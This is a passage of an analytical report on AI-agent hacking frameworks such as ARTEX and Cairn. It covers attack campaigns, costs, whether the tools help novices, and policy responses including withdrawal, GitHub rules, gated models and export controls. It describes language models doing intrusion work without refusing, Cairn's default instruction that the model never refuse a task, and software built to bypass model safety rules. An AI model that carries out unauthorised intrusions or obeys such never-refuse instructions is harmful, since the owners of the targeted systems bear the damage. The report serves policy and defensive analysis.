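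It is also unclear how many of the claimed intrusions succeeded. NorForge directly confirmed one, at a vendor of hardware parts. Deere, which makes farm equipment, said it had taken remedial action and found no sign that anyone had accessed sensitive information. The appliance maker SharkNinja said it had contained an intrusion on a separate product-support site, and the engine maker Cummins was investigating a possible attack on a website that a vendor ran for it. Reuters could not establish how much data, if any, the hacker took, and breaking into a company's website may not give an attacker access to its internal systems.

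The attack would still be cheap if the estimate were ten times too low. Each success would then have cost $500, including the cost of the failures. Successful projects ran for just under 23 hours on average, so that is about $22 for each hour of a successful run. A skilled human intruder would probably expect to be paid more. A hundred successes add up to about 2,300 hours of running time, or 96 days. The campaign began on 25 September and Reuters described it on 19 October, so the agents did this in less than four weeks by working on many sites at once.

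This operator did not need to get into any particular shop, so an 8% success rate mattered less than it would for a hired penetration tester. The spies in Unit 42's report had specific targets and succeeded against ten of at least 19. They had prepared more, and they retried some targets with a stronger model. The two rates are not strictly comparable, because Unit 42 counted any unauthorised access or data theft as a success, while the shop campaign sought lasting access to shopping and payment systems.

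### Whether novices can now do it

The FBI says in its alert that ARTEX lets "threat actors with minimal technical expertise" run complex operations against many targets at once. The campaigns support the claim that the framework makes attackers faster and lets them handle more targets. It is harder to establish that it lets novices run operations they couldn't otherwise run, because investigators usually see what an attacker did and not what the same person could have done without it.

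Many of the known users were not novices. Vapor Panda has been active since 2021, and CrowdStrike thinks it adopted ARTEX to gain more access in less time, not to pursue a new mission. *ARTEX at Scale* (Trent, 2026) describes a human operator directing the agents throughout that campaign. The spies in Unit 42's report often typed little more than a domain name and a one-line goal, but they were running a customised fork of Cairn with exploitation skills that the public version lacks. They had also loaded one task with a supplier's remote-access addresses and shared passwords, which somebody must have gathered beforehand.

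The shop hacker is more likely to have been a novice, because this person left more than a dozen control panels open on the internet. But the operator had apparently automated the supply of targets. The tasks listed shops in four countries within a set range of traffic, and software had already checked that each one accepted orders. This suggests someone who could program but was careless, or perhaps inexperienced at crime. Fagerland's method also favours finding careless operators, since it only reveals those who forget to lock their panels.

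A framework could plausibly supply attackers with skill as well as speed. Some of the flaws in Unit 42's report arise when a website lets one customer see or change things that belong to another. Conventional scanners often miss these because recognising them requires some idea of what the site is supposed to allow. A novice with a scanner would probably overlook them, but a language model can find some of them. This doesn't apply to weak and default passwords, which a novice could already try with older tools.

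Amazon reported that ARTEX lets smaller groups run several intrusion campaigns at once, which they could not do before. The tool may be saving labour, so that a competent crew of three can do the work of thirty without becoming more skilled. Whether it adds skill or only saves labour hardly matters to victims, but it affects whom a restriction would stop. If nobody published a framework, a small crew that already knows how to break in could write its own connecting code, while a novice could not.

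These frameworks make so many attempts that they set off alarms, which limits what an unskilled user can achieve. A novice may not know how to make them quieter or what to do once defenders respond. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, told Sabin that noisy attacks may be easier to detect, but that a thief only has to take something valuable before anyone stops the attack. Noise is a bigger problem for a spy who wants to stay hidden for months, so it gives the least protection against quick theft, which is probably what most novices would attempt.

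A controlled trial could separate gains in skill from gains in speed. Researchers would give similar groups of beginners the same practice network, one group with an AI pentest framework and the other with conventional tools and an ordinary chatbot, and compare how far they got. None of the incident reports contains such a comparison, and there was no comparison group for the Austrian student who did well in a hacking contest with an AI framework. The evidence so far makes it likely that these frameworks help beginners to some extent, but does not show how much.

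### The framework or the model

Even where AI clearly helped an attacker, the published framework may be only partly to blame. ARTEX works with almost any language model, including Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT, but the attackers' installations that investigators examined mostly used DeepSeek's Flash models. The FBI attributed this to the models' ability, their low price and the lack of any visible safeguards when the user described the work as penetration testing. Sam Rubin of Unit 42 told Sabin that open-weight models are getting close to the best commercial ones, and that their combination with tools like ARTEX and Cairn is hitting organisations hard.

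The spies who used Cairn ran 13 operations on Zhipu's GLM 5.2, eight on DeepSeek V4 Flash and four on the stronger DeepSeek V4 Pro. They seem to have switched to Pro when a target held out against Flash, which suggests they thought the model made a difference even with the same framework. Neither company's models refused the work. Cairn's publisher also contributed to this, because the framework's standard instructions tell the model never to refuse a task.

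Price matters because these frameworks use models heavily. Trent reports that planning alone took about 1.4 billion tokens (short pieces of text) of input in one Vapor Panda intrusion. Each extra ten cents per million tokens would add $140 to the cost. A state can easily afford that, but a petty criminal attacking a thousand shops would notice the difference in price between models, unless the access was stolen, as in the campaigns Amazon described.

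The framework's share of the harm is harder to measure. CrowdStrike counted about 45 attacks by AI agents in September 2026 and 126 in October, before the month was over. ARTEX came out in August and may have contributed to the rise, but open-weight models were also improving, and analysts were learning to recognise such attacks. Attackers could also choose other published frameworks. Fagerland mentions a criminal campaign against online marketplaces in which the attackers' server held three tools for running AI agents, Cairn, Hermes and Strix. Without ARTEX, some of its users would probably have used one of these instead, so the harm done with ARTEX is greater than the harm its release caused.

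## What withdrawal, restricted access and export controls achieve

Li Puhua removed ARTEX from GitHub on 8 October 2026, the day after CrowdStrike linked it to attacks on South Korean financial institutions. Li announced that ARTEX would become closed source and get no more updates. According to YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026), this could mean Li was keeping the code for private use or had stopped work on it. GitHub shows the same error page for deleted and hidden projects, so outsiders cannot tell whether Li deleted ARTEX or hid it.

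### Taking a framework back

ARTEX had been public for about ten weeks by then. Li had published it under an open-source licence that lets anyone copy, change and redistribute the code, and taking down the original does not cancel that permission. GitHub also leaves existing forks of a public project online when the owner removes the original. Li could stop supplying and improving ARTEX but had no practical way to recall it. Nor could Li go to court over pirated copies, as Fortra did with Cobalt Strike, because the licence allowed copying.

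Other people kept distributing ARTEX after Li removed the original. An English translation appeared on GitHub the same day and had nearly 18,500 stars (GitHub's bookmarks) by 24 November. Censys, a company that scans the internet, estimated that the original had collected at most 2,000. One fork is advertised as a continuously maintained open version, and somebody sells a commercial edition called ARTEX PRO. The security company ReversingLabs sorted 184 samples of ARTEX into 11 families of forks.

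For *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’*, Cox (2026) spoke to several people who were still distributing ARTEX. The title quotes one argument for continuing, and the headline of Cox's newsletter that day quotes a refusal: "I'm not going to remove the repository". Removing one more copy would not make ARTEX unavailable, but every distributor can make that argument. Some copies are also more useful than others, and a maintained, translated version helps a newcomer far more than an old archive does.

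The best evidence on what happened after Li took the code down comes from counts of consoles, the web control panels people use to operate ARTEX. Many operators leave them reachable from the open internet. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports 8,427 exposed consoles between 1 June and 24 November, a count it links to the malware-analysis company Intezer. Of those consoles, 7,596 first appeared after the removal. Fewer than ten new consoles a week appeared in August, compared with 900 to 1,300 a week after the removal.

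The Hacker News writes that removal was supposed to slow ARTEX down and that "the opposite happened". The count shows that ARTEX kept spreading, but not what would have happened if Li had left the code up. Growth had already sped up before the removal. Subtracting the later consoles leaves 831 from before it, and at the August rate only a few dozen of those can be from the summer, so new ones must have appeared at well over 100 a week in September and early October. ARTEX also became famous in the same weeks that it disappeared, as CrowdStrike, Microsoft and then the FBI published warnings about it. The removal may have put some people off while the publicity attracted many more.

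Censys found far fewer consoles: 1,465 in early November, according to *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns* (Poireault, 2026). About 650 of those were in two blocks of identically configured hosting, which left roughly 815 that looked like separate deployments. Most of the gap is probably because Censys counted consoles exposed at about the same time, while the larger figure includes every internet address that showed a console at any point in almost six months. The median console stayed reachable for only eight days, and an operator who moved to a new server was counted twice in the larger figure.

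That does not fully explain the difference between the counts, since the larger one included about 4,200 consoles online in its final week alone. But that week came nearly three weeks after the Censys report, and ARTEX was growing fast. The two teams may also have identified consoles differently. The figure of 815 is probably the better starting point for estimating the number of separate operators in early November, although many of them were researchers or legitimate testers. Both counts miss consoles behind firewalls, and Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reports the bureau's view that the true total is likely much higher.

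Withdrawal also made ARTEX riskier to use. YAC News describes a ready-made ARTEX package on a public software registry with a hidden backdoor that gave outsiders control of any computer running it. People downloaded the package about 9,000 times, and 62 exposed installations were running it in early November. A legitimate tester who used it could expose a client's network.

The second withdrawal was by ThreatBook, a Chinese security vendor that bought CyberStrikeAI in late September 2026 and ended the open-source version on 26 November, citing its use in attacks. ThreatBook offers a closed edition with more features to "verified enterprises only". This gave it a commercial reason to end the open-source version, though its concern about attacks may still be sincere. The project already had more than 1,300 forks by October, according to The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version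 of CyberStrikeAI* (2026), and independent copies were still available after the announcement.

### What GitHub will remove

GitHub could do more than Li or ThreatBook because it can also take down other people's copies, but its policy is mostly to leave them up. That policy dates from 2021, when GitHub, which Microsoft owns, angered researchers by removing a published exploit for Microsoft's Exchange mail server. GitHub's *Updates to our policies regarding exploits, malware, and vulnerability research* (2021) says the revision aimed to "enable, welcome, and encourage" dual-use security research, which could serve defence or attack.

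GitHub's rules allow people to post exploits and malware for research, and GitHub assumes that they mean well. The rules forbid using the site to directly support unlawful attacks that cause technical harm, for example by delivering malware to victims or managing command servers. In rare cases of very widespread abuse, GitHub may restrict dual-use content to disrupt a current attack that uses the site to distribute an exploit or malware. It usually requires visitors to log in to see the content, and removes content only as a last resort. Restrictions are temporary where possible, and GitHub may not use them to permanently purge every copy of a project.

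The exception doesn't fit ARTEX well. The abuse is certainly widespread, but the attacker downloads ARTEX once, before the attack, and runs it on a server elsewhere, so the victim's machine never fetches anything from GitHub. The published accounts of both withdrawals describe decisions by the owners and mention no action by GitHub.

A temporary restriction makes sense for a single exploit, which loses value as people install the patch. It achieves less against a framework, which can gain value with every new model. GitHub could change its rules to cover frameworks that attackers are using on a large scale, and removing the most popular forks would at least make a maintained copy harder to find. But GitHub would have to decide which frameworks to remove, and legitimate testers use the same ones. Determined users could also move to another site.

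### Products that stay with the seller

XBOW and Horizon3.ai sell automated penetration testing without publishing the software that does it, and both can turn customers away. XBOW tests web applications. Horizon3.ai's NodeZero also tests internal company networks, looking for ways to combine weak passwords, configuration mistakes and unpatched flaws.

Checking which systems a customer may attack matters more than checking the customer's identity. For tests run from the internet, Horizon3.ai requires customers to authorise the systems NodeZero finds before it attacks them. This prevents accidents, but a customer could lie about having permission unless the company also verifies ownership. Internal tests have a stronger safeguard because the customer must run part of NodeZero on a machine inside the network, which an attacker could do only after breaking in. CyberStrikeAI's open version came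 with only a written warning to get permission before testing systems, which the software could not enforce.

Open frameworks can keep detailed records too. CyberStrikeAI was advertised as having an "auditable workspace" in which users could replay a run. But the operator of an open framework holds the log and can delete it, while a vendor that runs tests on its own servers can keep a copy for investigators. The vendor then holds a list of its customers' weaknesses, which would be valuable to anyone who broke into its systems.

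Open frameworks are free apart from servers and model fees, while the price of commercial products also has to cover staff, support and profit. Governments can make commercial products more affordable without publishing any tools. The US National Security Agency, for example, has offered NodeZero, a commercial product, free to companies that supply the US military, many of them small. This addresses one argument for open release, that small organisations cannot afford good testing. But it helps only the organisations a government chooses to pay for, and a school in a poor country is unlikely to be one of them.

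Outsiders can examine and modify an open framework, but they have to judge a closed one mostly by its results. XBOW, which sells a closed system, has made that somewhat easier. In 2024 it published 104 web-security challenges that anyone can use to test a rival system. In 2025 its system reached the top of the US ranking on HackerOne, a site where companies pay people to report flaws. XBOW said that its system had found the flaws automatically, that staff had reviewed the findings, and that it had submitted nearly 1,060 reports. Companies had fixed 130 of the flaws by the time of the announcement, according to XBOW, while other reports were still under review or duplicates. HackerOne's customers had no reason to favor XBOW, so these results are better evidence than a vendor's own test, but they don't show researchers why the system fails.

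### Gated models

Companies can also restrict the model, as OpenAI does through Trusted Access for Cyber, which it announced in February 2026. Individuals who want fewer refusals on security work verify their identity, companies can apply for whole teams, and researchers who need still more permissive models apply separately. The rules still prohibit approved users from stealing data, deploying malware or testing systems without permission.

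In April 2026 OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse legitimate security work less often. OpenAI said the model could also help analyse compiled programs without their source code. It first supplied the model to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers, and warned that it might limit access where it could not see how customers used it. Because an identity check does little to predict what a customer will do, this restriction depends heavily on monitoring after approval.

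Attackers do not always need to pass such checks. In the South Korean campaign, they used ARTEX with Anthropic's Claude, according to Poireault. Censys found 43 ARTEX hosts running software that passes requests to models or resells access to them. If a reseller holds the account, the model company may know the reseller's identity but nothing about the person sending the request. Attackers who steal access keys avoid the check.

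Open-weight models, such as the cheap DeepSeek ones behind most of the ARTEX installations that investigators examined, are a larger gap. Restricting access to OpenAI's best model doesn't stop an attacker who is satisfied with one of those. It can keep the newest abilities from that attacker for the months until open models catch up, which gives defenders time to look for flaws. This delay helps well-protected targets most and does little for a company with a default password, which a much weaker model can find.

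Restrictions still seem to make less skilled criminals work somewhat harder. *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* (Otto, 2026) quotes Ian Gray of Flashpoint, which sells intelligence about criminal forums. Gray has seen Russian-speaking criminals offer to work for free to learn how to run the frameworks, and others look for models without safety rules. "The frameworks themselves are free," he says. He expects criminals to start selling hosted services that supply everything for a fee, as they already do with ransomware. Buyers could then attack without understanding the framework or finding a model.

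Some software already makes it easy to bypass a model's safety rules. Italy's cybersecurity agency described attacks that used DeepSeek Harness, a program for running AI agents, with an added component for this purpose. Rules that a model has learned to follow offer little protection when the attacker controls everything the model reads.

Moonshot, the Chinese company behind Kimi, removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro to limit its hacking skills. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The earlier Kimi model had scored 33%. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November.

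The change doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. That would matter to an attacker with one attempt, but frameworks can try again or move to another target. The result also suggests that much of a model's hacking ability comes from general programming and problem-solving skill, which a developer cannot remove without ruining the product. A buyer with the weights can also train the model further on the missing material. Removing the material still means that an attacker has to supply the knowledge, whereas an attacker facing a refusal only has to persuade the model to use it. Moonshot gave up some performance that legitimate testers would have valued, in return for a modest reduction in risk.

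### Export controls

The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among 42 countries, including the United States, Russia and most of Europe but not China, on which military and dual-use goods should need an export licence. It isn't a treaty, and each member implements it through its own laws. In December 2013 the members added entries on "intrusion software", largely because European companies had been selling spyware to repressive governments.

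The definition of intrusion software covers software designed to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a computer's protective measures. The software must also either extract or change data, or alter a program's normal path so that the program carries out outside instructions. The members controlled the systems that create, deliver, operate or communicate with intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself. The aim was to cover spyware sellers without making every infected computer a controlled export.

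Security researchers objected that the wording also covered their work. When the US Commerce Department proposed a strict version in May 2015, companies complained that they might need a licence to tell a foreign colleague about a flaw. The department dropped the proposal, and the United States went back to renegotiate. In December 2017 the Wassenaar members exempted technology exchanged to disclose a vulnerability to those responsible for fixing it, or to respond to a cyber incident. They also narrowed the wording on operating and communicating with intrusion software to "command and control". The exemptions cover knowledge, so a company selling a finished attack tool cannot rely on them.

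The United States published its rule in October 2021, and it took effect in March 2022. The rule created a licence exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, which lets companies send controlled tools to most countries without applying each time. The exception is unavailable for destinations such as Iran and North Korea. It mostly excludes government customers in a longer list of countries, including China and Russia, and restricts sales to many private customers there. Exporters cannot use the exception if they know, or have reason to know, that the customer will attack systems without the owner's permission.

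These rules hardly apply to an open framework. Wassenaar's lists do not control software that anyone can obtain and pass on without restriction, and US regulations exclude software published on those terms. An American programmer who posted a framework like ARTEX on GitHub would normally need no export licence, even though people in Iran could download it. If the programmer sold the same framework privately to an Iranian customer, export law could apply.

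Export controls are best suited to products that are sold, but they cover a product only if its function matches their definition. A framework that creates and controls hidden programs on victims' machines probably qualifies, while one that only scans for flaws and guesses passwords may not. That would leave out some serious attacks, since several of the known campaigns relied on weak passwords and exposed services. If the product does qualify, the seller has to consider where the customer is and whether it belongs to a government. A careful gated-access programme would check roughly the same things.

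A customer of a hosted service may never receive the software. The US Commerce Department has generally treated a foreign user's remote access to software as a service, not an export. A test that XBOW runs entirely on its own servers could therefore fall outside the rule, although US sanctions still forbid dealings with some customers. The status of NodeZero's internal tests is less clear, because the customer has to install part of the system. The controls are most burdensome for sellers who transfer a tool to a known customer and hardly affect publishers who release it to everyone.

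The US rules would not have stopped ARTEX or CyberStrikeAI, since both came from China. On 16 October 2026, eight days after Li's withdrawal, China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models and agents. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that one aim is to prevent misuse. The draft covers deploying restricted models abroad but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It also exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers.

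The exemption would presumably cover the version of ARTEX that Li published and the forks that copied it. A new closed edition of ARTEX and the edition of CyberStrikeAI that ThreatBook now sells might need licences if the final list covers that kind of agent. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) notes that, until China settles the list, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance. The Chinese government would learn from registration which foreign customers were buying them, but not who had downloaded a copy from GitHub.
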